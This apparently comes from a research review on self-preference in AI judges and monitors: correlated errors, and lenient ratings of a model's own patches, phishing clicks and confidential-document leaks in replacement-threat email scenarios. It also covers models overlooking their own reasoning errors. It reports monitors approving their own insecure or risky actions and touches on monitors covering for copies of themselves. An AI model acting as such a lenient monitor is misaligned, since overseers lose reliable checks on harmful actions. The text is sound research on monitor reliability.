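A judge may also back its own wrong answer because it repeats the mistake when reviewing it. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that when a model is asked the same multiple-choice question many times, its wrong answers are not necessarily spread evenly over the options. A second attempt by the same model is therefore a weak check on the first.

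Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for pairs of more accurate models. If a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, it will pass every error it shares with the model it is judging. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models in this way, especially models from the judge's own company.

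An invented example shows how much this matters for review. An author model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Two reviewers each answer the questions themselves and approve the author's answer if it matches their own. Both reviewers also get 20 wrong, but one makes mostly the same errors as the author, while the other's errors are unrelated.

| | Reviewer with similar errors | Reviewer with unrelated errors |
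|---|---|---|
| Also wrong on the author's 20 errors | 16 | 4 |
| Gives the same wrong answer as the author | 14 | 2 |
| False-approval rate | 70% | 10% |
| Wrong on the author's 80 correct answers | 4 | 16 |
| False-rejection rate | 5% | 20% |

For reviewers of this kind,

false-approval rate = chance that the reviewer is wrong when the author is wrong × chance that their wrong answers match.

The reviewers are equally accurate, and neither bases its verdicts on who wrote the answers. Yet about 16% of the answers that the similar reviewer approves are wrong, compared with 3% for the less similar reviewer. However, the less similar reviewer wrongly rejects four times as many correct answers.

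*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures the overlap by dividing the number of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. In the example, this is 14 out of 24 (58%) for the similar reviewer and 2 out of 36 (6%) for the other.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models checking solutions were biased towards accepting wrong ones from themselves and from other models in their family. Checkers also accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own. Similar solutions tend to share wording as well as errors, so familiarity with the wording could contribute to this result.

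Shared mistakes can affect the results even with the matched-answer control. A judge may still believe its own wrong answer but recognise that another model's different answer is wrong, and this would count as excess self-preference. However, agreement about the answer does not seem to explain all of the excess, because Qwen2.5-72B still showed some when the wrong answers were identical.

### Disguising the author

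If style causes the bias, changing the style should reduce it. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each answer consisted of a choice and a short reason. They focused on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong and the competing answer was right.

In a first test, an outside model replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. This raised the share of correct verdicts from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral Small and from 28.8% to 32.2% for Kimi K2. Human raters found no difference in quality between the original and edited answers. The edits had much less effect when judges compared two other models' answers, so the judge's own wording evidently mattered.

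The evidence is weaker for Mahbub and Feng's proposal that the edits worked by preventing recognition. Mistral Small rarely recognised its own answers even before the edits, and its overall recognition rate fell only from 8.3% to 7.1%. In a test on code, an outside model rewrote programs in a different style without changing their output. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy against GPT-3.5 Turbo then rose from 22.7% to 54.5%, while its recognition rate barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%. Another possible explanation is that the edits made the text less familiar to the model, since small edits tend to change a text's perplexity most for the model that wrote it.

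Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer in its own style. The bias grew, although it should have shrunk if recognition by style or familiarity were the cause, and the judges also became better at identifying their own answers. Mahbub and Feng conclude that when style no longer distinguishes the answers, a judge relies on which one it agrees with. Of these tests, this one gives the best evidence for shared mistakes, although paraphrasing could also have made some of the rival answers worse.

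Style still had some effect. In a last experiment, Mahbub and Feng paired the rival's correct answer with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's wrong answer with the rival's explanation. The three larger judges became more likely to pick the correct answer, apparently because its explanation was in their own words, even though that answer contradicted their earlier one. The two smaller judges became less likely to pick it.

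### Steering internal activations

Other researchers have tried to change the bias with activation steering. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. The researchers add a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to these numbers as the model computes them.

Ackerman and Panickssery built a vector from the difference between a model's activations on its own texts and on human texts, using cases where it had judged authorship correctly. Adding the vector made the model claim nearly any text as its own, and subtracting it made the model deny authorship. The model therefore has an internal representation that controls claims of authorship. These results don't show whether the same representation also drives its ratings of quality.

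In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used steering vectors to directly change a model's preference for its own output. Llama-3.1-8B compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three outside models judged which were better. Three of the four steering vectors reversed 97% of the votes that Llama had wrongly given to its own summaries. A written warning about the bias reversed none of them.

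But those three vectors also reversed between 47% and 93% of the votes that Llama had rightly given to its own summaries. Two of them left about four-fifths of its correct votes for GPT-3.5 unchanged. The vectors seem to have pushed votes away from Llama's summaries whether or not those summaries were better, which makes them of little use to a reviewer. The experiment also counted every wrong vote for Llama's own summary as bias, when some were probably ordinary errors of judgment. The experiment shows that researchers can shift such votes from inside the model, but not that recognition caused them.

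### What carries over to a short tool call

These experiments mostly used summaries, answers and explanations. A call that deletes "old_test_env" is little more than a fixed format, a command and a path, so two models that choose the same action may write identical calls. If they do, a reviewer can't use style or perplexity to tell which model wrote the call.

The closest comparison is the story-selection task of Chae and colleagues, in which models chose among ready-made sentences. After adjustment, the models showed almost no self-preference on average, even though their choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. A distinctive choice of action may therefore not be enough for a model to recognise and favour that choice as its own.

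Calling a selection "your own selection" rather than attributing it to "another language model" raised the judges' scores by 0.43 points on a 7-point scale, regardless of who had made it. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, however, revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced self-preference, by about 8%. Labels do not always work in the model's favour, but they can affect ratings even when there is no writing style to recognise. An agent's conversation gives a similar cue when it shows a call in the model's own turn.

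Familiarity could still affect a choice between different calls, since an agent's usual command may be more predictable to it than a safer but rarer one. But the least predictable parts of a tool call are often the ones that matter, such as the path to delete. A reviewer that assigns a high probability to the wrong path could easily make the same mistake itself.

The shared-mistakes explanation applies most directly to agents, because the mistakes lie in the choice of action rather than its wording. An agent that mistook a junction for an ordinary folder when it proposed a deletion may make the same mistake when it reviews the proposal, even if the command is reworded. This is an inference from question-answering and similar tasks. G. and Lindsey, for instance, did not test agents, whose own text alternates with tool results and file contents.

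A written plan shows more of a model's style than a tool call does. Mahbub and Feng's larger judges responded to reasons written in their own words, and an agent's plan usually includes such reasons. A reviewer that reads the plan along with the call is therefore more likely to be influenced by recognising the text as its own, or by finding it familiar, than one that sees only the call.

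## Judging the same action more leniently when it appears as the model's own

A command to delete "old_test_env" may not reflect any model's style, but its place in the conversation still marks it as the reviewer's own. Khullar and colleagues measured how this placement affects the verdict by showing models the same action in different layouts.

The study covers models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ranging from GPT-5 Nano to Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. It counts ten models but lists eleven, and its ranking of results omits only GPT-4o.

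### One patch in three layouts

In the code-review test, the reviewer gets a description of a bug and a patch (a set of changes to a program's code) meant to fix it, and rates the patch from 1 (completely incorrect) to 10 (fully correct). Every layout uses the same scoring guide. For example, a patch that fails most tests gets 3 or 4, and one expected to pass them all gets 9 or 10.

- **Baseline:** A user message in a new conversation presents "a proposed code patch" and asks for a rating with a brief explanation. It does not name an author.
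- **Same reply:** The user asks the model to write a patch and then to rate "your patch", all in one answer.
- **Follow-up:** The patch stands in an assistant turn, as the model's previous answer. A new user message then asks the model to rate "the above patch".

The measure of bias is the score shift. For an action *i*,

Δ(*i*) = r_self(*i*) − r_base(*i*),

where r_self is the rating when the layout presents the action as the model's own, and r_base is the baseline rating. If a failing patch gets 3 in the baseline layout and 6 as a follow-up, the shift is +3. For correctness, a positive shift is lenient. For risk the signs are reversed, so a fall from 8 to 5 is a shift of −3 and is also lenient.

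Khullar and colleagues ran both on-policy and off-policy tests. In the off-policy tests, they could put another model's patch into the reviewer's assistant turn, a technique known as prefilling.

Several variations of the baseline request, such as asking the model to judge fairly or telling it that another model had written the text, made little difference to the ratings.

### Code that passes or fails its tests

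The best evidence comes from code correctness, because a test suite shows which patches were right. Khullar and colleagues used SWE-bench, a set of real software problems with tests for each. They picked problems that an older 70B Llama model had failed to solve, so that wrong but plausible patches would be common. Each model wrote one patch per problem and rated it from 0 to 10.

In the baseline layout, the ratings separated passing from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model rated its patch in the same reply and to 0.92 when it did so in a follow-up. Given one passing and one failing patch, the reviewer therefore ranks them in the wrong order about 1 time in 100 in the baseline layout, about 11 times in 100 in the same reply, and about 8 times in 100 in a follow-up.

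Ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of passing ones, which is why the ranking got worse. Khullar and colleagues also define a separation gap,

gap = average rating of failing patches − average rating of passing patches,

which should be well below zero. Suppose the averages are 3 and 9 in the baseline layout, a gap of −6. If self-attribution raises them to 5 and 9.5, the gap shrinks to −4.5.

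The high baseline figure helps to rule out shared mistakes as the cause. A model that could not detect the error in its own patch would miss it in every layout. This reviewer evidently detected errors when the patch arrived in a user message, but judged the same patch more leniently when it appeared in its own turn. However, an AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high for a reviewer that only reads the code. Many of the failing patches may have had obvious faults, and the effect could be larger or smaller for subtle faults.

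The paper is inconsistent about which model gave these ratings. The text identifies Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, but the caption of the matching plot describes GPT-5 as rating its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 as the outside reviewer of those patches. The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 is the same in either case.

### How a modest shift can multiply false approvals

How much a drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89 affects approvals depends on where the flawed proposals score relative to the threshold. In an invented example, a reviewer rates ten flawed and ten sound patches, first in a new conversation and then as follow-ups. When rated as follow-ups, the flawed patches gain two points each and the sound ones gain nothing.

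| | New conversation | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of flawed patches | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 |
| Ratings of sound patches | 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Flawed patches approved at 7 or above | 1 | 5 |
| Sound patches rejected at that threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed patches approved at 9 or above | 0 | 1 |
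| Sound patches rejected at that threshold | 2 | 2 |

The AUROC falls by only 0.06, but the false-approval rate at a threshold of 7 rises from 10% to 50%. Raising the threshold to 9 brings the false-approval rate back to 10% but also rejects two of the ten sound patches.

Khullar and colleagues tested approval decisions using only patches that contained a security weakness and that the reviewing model had written itself. The model rated each patch's security risk and recommended whether to approve the change, block it or refer it to someone else. In one setting, self-attribution made the model five times as likely to approve an insecure patch.

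Every patch in this set was insecure, so every approval was a false approval. This makes the result more directly relevant to pre-action review than a shift in ratings would be. It does not establish rubber-stamping, because a fivefold rise could be from 2% to 10% or from 18% to 90%, and a false-rejection rate cannot be calculated from a set with no sound patches. The sample also includes only cases where the model had already written insecure code, so the increase applies to flawed proposals, not to all of an agent's proposals.

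### Risky clicks and leaked documents

An earlier workshop version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), has the most detailed figures on computer use. In these tests, a model operates a simulated computer with commands such as clicking and typing. The high-risk scenarios were 65 phishing attempts and other scams. The model first rated the risk of a hypothetical action, such as clicking a phishing link, then rated it again after the researchers put the action into the model's own turn.

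The average risk rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 82 to 61 in the follow-up layout. The mean fall was 20.4 points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 22.4). If the software blocked every action rated above 70, the average high-risk click would go from blocked to allowed. The abstract of *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* describes the action as rated 20% less risky. That figure matches the fall in points, but the fall is about 25% of the starting rating.

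The shift was smaller in the same-reply layout, at −15.6 points, although the text of the workshop version describes that layout as the stronger one. The 2026 paper concludes that the same-reply layout is worse, and its AUROC figures support this, but approvals of insecure patches rose most in follow-ups. Which layout is worse seems to depend on the task.

The computer-use result is only a loose guide to pre-action review, because the baseline question concerned an action the model might take, while the other layouts presented the action as already taken. A reviewer that has seen a click cause no visible harm may have some reason to lower its risk estimate, but in a pre-action review nothing has happened yet. The code tests are closer to pre-action review, since a patch is still a proposal when the model rates it.

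Some models also refused to accept that they had performed the harmful action, or substituted a safer one, and Khullar and colleagues left these cases out. These were probably the cases in which the model objected most strongly, so the remaining ones may overstate the average shift for a model confronted with such an action. But an agent that would never click the link would not propose clicking it either, so the omission matters less for reviews of real proposals.

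Another on-policy test builds on scenarios by Lynch and colleagues in which an AI assistant handles a company's email under the threat of replacement and can forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real disclosure at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline layout, but at 0 when the layout presented it as the model's own action. A reviewer whose ratings shift this way would approve actions it would otherwise rate as highly risky.

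Such reversals were occasional. Across the computer-use settings, lenient reversals were 5 to 10 times as common as harsh ones. Random variation between runs would make the two equally common only if low and high baseline ratings were also equally common. In a set made up mostly of dangerous actions, few ratings start near 0, so few can jump to 10. Some of the asymmetry may therefore come from the choice of scenarios. The average shift of 20 points does not have this problem, because the researchers chose the high-risk scenarios by their content, not by the models' ratings.

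### Essays and exam questions

The effect is weaker and less consistent outside agent tasks. The workshop version reports the share of items that models judged more leniently or more harshly when the layout presented the text or answer as their own.

| Task | Layout | More lenient | Harsher | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in essays on ethical dilemmas | Same reply | 48.4% | 26.6% | 25.0% |
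| Harm in essays on ethical dilemmas | Follow-up | 57.3% | 14.6% | 28.2% |
| Harm, multiple choice | Same reply | 70.4% | 21.9% | 8.3% |
| Harm, multiple choice | Follow-up | 48.0% | 40.8% | 15.2% |
| Correctness, open questions | Same reply | 34.1% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| Correctness, multiple choice | Same reply | 65.0% | 29.9% | 5.1% |

Lenient shifts outnumber harsh ones in every row, but only narrowly for multiple-choice harm ratings in follow-ups. The figures in that row add up to 104%, so at least one is wrong. The text of the workshop version gives a lower lenient share for essays, about a quarter in the same reply and a third in follow-ups. On open questions, the average gain was 0.97 points out of 10.

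The multiple-choice test controls for anchoring, which here means rating any option higher merely because the conversation has already singled it out. The model rates every option, picks one and then rates them all again. The researchers can also insert an option that the model did not pick. Anchoring alone would raise the ratings of inserted options as much as that of the model's real choice, so a larger gain for the real choice indicates that the model is favouring its own decision. Models did favour the options they had picked in this test.

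A model may also have changed its mind for good reasons between the first rating and the choice, and a higher second rating would then not be bias. To reduce that problem, the researchers included 1,000 invented questions with no right answer, for which no increase in confidence is justified. Models still became highly confident in their answers to these questions after giving them.

It is harder to tell which models are most biased. Khullar and colleagues rank ten models by average shift on the essays, from +0.74 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to −2.42 for Gemma 3 27B, and label higher values as more biased towards oneself. By that label, seven of the ten models were harsher on essays attributed to them, and the average shift was about −0.5. But Khullar and colleagues also write that models rated such essays *less* harmful. The two accounts would be consistent if the numbers were changes in rated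 harm, with negative values meaning leniency. Gemma would then be the most lenient of the ten rather than the strictest.

### Telling the model who wrote it

Telling a model that it had written a patch affected its risk rating much less than placing the patch in the model's own turn. Khullar and colleagues showed models identical insecure patches in a user message and said that the reviewer had written them, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote them. Across these three conditions, each model's average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. When the patch appeared in the model's own turn, its risk rating fell well below that range.

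The labels that Chae and colleagues put on story selections had an effect of roughly similar size. Labels can shift a rating slightly, but a reviewer that doesn't respond to them may still be biased in a follow-up review.

The tests that Anthropic publishes with its models also vary a label. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, describes the method. A small Claude model generated records of an agent at work. In some of them the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself more permissions or misleading the user. The model under test was told that either Claude or another company's leading model had produced the record, and then scored how safe the agent's behaviour was. The bias is the difference between the scores under the two labels. None of the models under test had produced the records, so recognising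 their own work could not affect the result.

Claude Haiku 4.5 judged records more leniently when they were labelled as Claude's, especially when its system prompt identified it as Claude. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between, with a noticeable bias in three of four versions of the test. An earlier version of Mythos Preview showed a difference of less than 0.1 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

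Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias toward actions presented as its own. The bias is 0.1 points out of 10, which would rarely change a decision.

Anthropic runs the test because it uses Claude models to review the behaviour of other Claude models and wants to know whether they cover for one another. Varying the label on outside material is reasonable for that purpose, but the test has little bearing on an agent that reviews its own call in the same conversation. A model could show no bias on the test and still have the bias that Khullar and colleagues found, since their models also barely responded to labels.

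*The Quiet Bundling* is less closely related to these tests. It examined Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex as code reviewers, and neither agent rated code from its own company more favourably. An agent that doesn't favour its company's code could still be lenient towards its own last proposal.

### Why fixed test sets can miss the bias

Khullar and colleagues had models rate one another's patches to check whether an off-policy test would reveal the bias. For each combination of reviewer and author model, they averaged the difference between the follow-up and baseline ratings. The bias was concentrated where a model reviewed its own patches. It was mostly weak or absent when a model reviewed another model's patches, even though those patches appeared in the reviewer's own turn. Risk ratings of code and ratings of short stories about moral dilemmas showed a similar pattern.

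In the code-correctness test, both self-attributing layouts had an AUROC of 0.99 off-policy, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 on-policy. A developer who tested the follow-up layout on another model's patches would see no loss of accuracy and might set an approval threshold based on that result. The live agent's flawed patches would then get higher ratings than the developer expected, and more of them would pass.

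If the plot's caption is right and two different models supplied these ratings, a difference in ability could explain some of the gap between 0.99 and 0.89. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because the model that did worse in its own turn matched the outside reviewer when the patches came in a user message (the on-policy baseline of 0.99). According to an appendix, reviewers in the cross-model tests were also told that a different model wrote the output, which would change the stated author along with the real one. This probably matters little, since labels alone typically moved ratings by at most half a point.

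A test of self-review needs to use proposals the agent has just generated itself. Fixed examples can measure how well a reviewer spots errors in general, but they can seriously underestimate how many it will let through when it reviews its own work. Khullar and colleagues raise this concern about confessions, a method by Joglekar and colleagues in which a model reports on its own answer after giving it. The report comes in the same conversation as the answer, which is the arrangement in which the bias appears.

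Computer use is an exception to the pattern. The researchers wrote the scenarios and inserted the risky clicks themselves, so the test was entirely off-policy, yet the ratings still fell by about 20 points out of 100. One possible reason is that a click, like a short tool call, carries no sign of who chose it, whereas a patch has variable names, comments and a style that may seem unfamiliar to the reviewer. If so, the reviewer would accept an inserted click as its own more readily than an inserted patch. Short tool calls would then be more prone to the bias than long pieces of code, and fixed test sets would detect the bias better in short tool calls. None of these studies tested that explanation directly, and the switch from a hypothetical action to a completed one could also explain the drop.

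### What could cause the leniency

For code, the gap between the two layouts varied by author, so a harsher prompt alone does not explain it. A user message that presents "a proposed patch" may invite more criticism than a casual follow-up question, but that effect should be the same for every author.

Repetition may contribute to this leniency, but it doesn't seem to fully explain it. If an agent writes a patch and the review message quotes it, the reviewer sees the text twice, and text may seem more acceptable the second time. But in the follow-up prompt for code correctness, the patch appears only once, in the assistant turn. Repetition should also raise the ratings of other models' patches when the layout is the same, and those ratings hardly changed. It could still add to the effect in products that quote the proposal back to the agent. Comparing ratings of a patch after one appearance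 and after two, all in user messages, would show by how much.

The model's reasoning for the patch might also influence its review, because that reasoning is still in its context when the review begins. This can't fully explain the bias, which persisted in tests that removed the reasoning and left only the finished output.

Khullar and colleagues prefer to compare this leniency to people's commitment to their own choices. People often put more money into a failing project because they started it, and they remember the options they chose as better than they were. A language model may have picked up the same habits from the human writing it was trained on. Its later training as an assistant also rewards behaving like one coherent character, and a character who has just clicked a link would tend to defend that decision.

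On its own, this account predicts leniency towards anything in the assistant's turn, because the character appears to have done whatever is written there. The computer-use results fit this prediction, but the cross-model results for code do not, because reviewers were about as strict with another model's patch placed in their own turn as they were in the baseline layout. Something about the model's own text must therefore matter too, and Khullar and colleagues infer that models somehow recognise their own answers.

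That inference is hard to reconcile with the weak evidence for self-recognition. Familiarity might be enough to produce the effect. A patch in a model's usual wording reads like a natural continuation of its turn, so the model could treat it as settled, while a patch in someone else's wording may fit less smoothly. This would explain why position and authorship both matter for code. The experiments did not separate recognition from familiarity, and no one has yet shown a mechanism inside the model for either.

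The cause matters to people who study scheming, an AI system's deliberate pursuit of hidden aims, because they worry that a monitor might knowingly cover for another copy of itself. Khullar and colleagues think their models were very unlikely to be doing that, but the effect on approvals was similar because the monitor judged its own actions leniently. They conclude that evidence that a model is not scheming does not make it a trustworthy monitor of itself, and that a monitor's leniency towards its own actions is not good evidence of scheming.

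### Longer reasoning and longer tasks

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the risk of insecure patches, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. In some cases the bias did weaken as the reasoning got longer. They suggest that long reasoning makes the rated text less like something the model has just produced, so the review becomes more like an off-policy one. If so, longer reasoning may weaken the bias without making the reviewer more careful.

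This result comes from one model and one task. Reasoning could still help where a flaw is hard to find, because the reviewer must then detect the error as well as judge it severely enough. In the code-correctness test, the reviewer could already tell good patches from bad ones at baseline, so reasoning had little room to improve detection.

The prompts were also much simpler than an agent's working conversation. Each contained one patch or action by a model, followed by a request for a rating. A coding agent may make dozens of calls before the one that needs review, with tool results and user messages in between. The bias might grow over such a task, because rejecting the last step could mean admitting that earlier ones were wrong. It might also shrink, because a tool result can show that something has failed and because the proposal becomes a smaller part of what the reviewer reads. Khullar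 and colleagues tested neither possibility.

They also did not test compaction, in which software replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary to save space. Compaction could turn an agent's earlier actions from assistant turns into a report in a user message. If position causes the bias, the agent might then rate the same action more strictly after compaction than before it. A long-running agent's standards could therefore change partway through a task for a reason its developer could not see in the instructions.

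Models rarely take seriously harmful actions of their own accord, and the study had few examples. Most of its dangerous actions came from scenarios designed to produce them. The size of the bias in ordinary use is therefore unknown. Its size in current models is also unknown, because every model in the study came out in 2025 or earlier.

A developer can measure this bias in a particular agent without knowing which of its proposals are flawed. They save the agent's real proposals and have the same model rate each one several times as a follow-up in the original conversation and several times in a new one. The bias is any consistent difference between the two average ratings.

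## Why models overlook their own errors while reasoning

A model that is still reasoning has to notice its errors unprompted, whereas in a follow-up review it is asked to judge its proposal. Suppose an agent planning a deletion writes "old_test_env holds only ordinary folders", which is false because one of them is a junction. Everything it writes next, including the deletion command, builds on that sentence unless the agent stops to question it.

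An agent may fail to question a wrong sentence in its own reasoning because it lacks the knowledge to recognize the error, in which case it needs more information or a more capable model. It may also have that knowledge but not use it, and then a small change to the prompt or the training may be enough.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate these possibilities by inserting the same error either in the model's own turn, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model then answered. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the inserted text is "The answer is 3." The model ended its answer there when the text was in its own turn, but corrected it to 2 when the text was in the user's message.

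The test covered 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school mathematics problems into which GPT-4.1 had written a mistake, and 448 harder problems with genuine mistakes by language models. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message),

where accuracy is the share of items on which the model still reaches the right final answer. On the school problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached it 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when the error was in its own turn. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 0.971, or 97.1%. A value of zero would mean that the placement made no difference.

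The average blind spot across 14 open models that do not write long reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Because the measure is a ratio, it is a poor guide to how well a model corrects errors overall. On the harder problems, Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 89%, but it corrected only 18% of the errors even when they came from the user.

The two conditions differ in more than the apparent author. A finished answer in the model's own turn is a natural place to stop, while a user's message calls for a new reply. A model that ignores the user's wrong answer and solves the problem from scratch counts as having corrected it. Tsui accepts that the design cannot separate the effect of attribution from that of position, and limits the claim to conversational role.

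The on-policy check is more relevant to agents. Tsui took errors that three small Qwen and Llama models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The formula is no use here because accuracy in the model's own turn is zero by definition. The models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the errors. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors that a model could have caught but didn't. About nine in ten of these errors went uncorrected both in the model's own turn and in the user's message. The blind spot is large for inserted errors that a model can recognise, but a model may be unable to recognise many of its natural errors wherever they appear.

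### Correction markers and training data

Correction markers are words such as "Wait", "But" and "However" that often introduce a change of mind. Tsui added one right after the error inserted in the model's own turn, then let the model continue. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models.

| Condition | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in own turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
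| Error in own turn, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Error in own turn, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Error in own turn, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Adding the word "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The word carries no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors.

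However, every item in this test contained an error, so a model that took "Wait" as proof of a mistake would do well on it but abandon right answers elsewhere. *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, shows the harm of excessive doubt, though with a separate correction step instead of a marker. Across five models without extended reasoning, that step improved 233 answers and worsened 342. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found a fault that wasn't there, which would be a false rejection in a pre-action review.

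Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. In several standard collections, the median example contains no correction markers, because people prefer to write and reward polished answers. In two collections of long reasoning, the median example contains 30 and 170 markers, respectively. Training on polished answers therefore gives a model few examples of a writer making a mistake and then correcting it.

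To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, over 98% of them not mathematical. The blind spot fell by 76% on average across the three sets. On the school problems, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's own turn, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when it was in the user's message. Both changes narrowed the gap, but most of the narrowing came from the rise in accuracy on errors in the model's own turn.

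Tsui also found an internal signal for conversational role by comparing a model's activations in the two conditions. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards the pattern for a user's message raised its accuracy on the school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while steering equally strongly in a random direction had no effect. "Wait" barely changed the role signal, so a model can start correcting itself in at least two ways, only one of which involves that signal.

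### Naming an error and avoiding it

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. In other versions, they also repeated the claim verbatim in a user message, a tool result or a block of stored memory, all of which appear in an agent's conversation. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

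In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these outside labels raised the correction rate significantly. The best label added between 23 and 93 percentage points. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B corrected 16.7% of claims when they appeared in its own reasoning and 70% when they were repeated as stored memory. Repeating the claim within its own reasoning added only 6.7 points, so repetition alone does not explain the gain. Setting the repeated claim apart with brackets or a neutral tag brought the rate to between 33% and 40%, which suggests that separation accounts for part of the gain and the role label for the rest. The tool-result label was less reliable than the others. For Llama-3.3-70B on arithmetic, it added 3.3 points, while the memory label added 86.7.

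These rates overstate the effect on final answers, which changed little. Models often recalculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one. Chen, Su and colleagues also used only 30 tasks per combination and selected tasks on which the model had failed to correct the claim unprompted.

Another of their tests did find an effect on final answers. Qwen2.5-72B, on problems it had originally solved, adopted a wrong claim about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from outside. The two results are hard to reconcile, though differences in the prompts and the choice of problems may explain the discrepancy.

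Silent recalculation helps an agent only if it also changes the call. The agent might work out the right path in its reasoning and still issue the command it had already drafted.

### A formal model of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose that errors persist when they grow inside the model as it writes. Let *h*ₜ be the model's internal state at token *t*. A matrix *J*ₜ describes how a small change in one state alters the next, and multiplying these matrices over a stretch of text gives an operator *F*. The spectral radius ρ of *F* is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If ρ is below 1, repeated application of *F* shrinks an error towards nothing. Their main theorem holds that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ ≥ 1. A further theorem holds that a correction marker works exactly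 when its relative strength κ satisfies

κ > (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ).

Both theorems rest on three assumptions:

- The matrices *J*ₜ have bounded size.
- Each state is the previous state plus a smooth update.
- The largest eigenvalue of *F* occurs only once.

The assumption about states does not fit transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Transformers add updates to a state from layer to layer within a single token, not from one token to the next. The proof also treats an outside error as text and an internal error as a disturbance of the state, whereas Tsui inserted the same text in both places.

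The threshold for markers has a more basic problem. At ρ = 0.8 it is 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11, but the main theorem implies that such a model has no blind spot to remove. At ρ = 1.2 the threshold is negative, so any marker would pass, however weak. The proof also derives the opposite inequality, with κ *below* the threshold. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their estimates of ρ correlate closely with measured blind spots. That correlation may be worth checking independently, but these theorems do not explain it.

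### What reasoning models do after their first answer

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before answering, had little or no blind spot on Tsui's test. For several of them, the most common first word after an inserted error was "Wait". Such models check their work constantly, but the checks may not find the errors.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. Another model marked every line that gave a possible final answer. People reviewed 426 of the marked answers and judged 94% of them correctly marked. The paper counts the text between one marked answer and the next as a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if a right answer stays right or a wrong answer stays the same, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. The rest replace one wrong answer with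 another or turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Over 90% of reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and for most models under 2% corrected one. The text after the first candidate answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in checks made earlier in the reasoning. The study used GPT-5 to classify reflective steps as rethinking, in which a model changes its approach, or rechecking, in which it verifies an intermediate result. Rechecks made up roughly 40% to 58% of Qwen3-8B's reflective steps, and 85% to 95% of the rechecks found no error.

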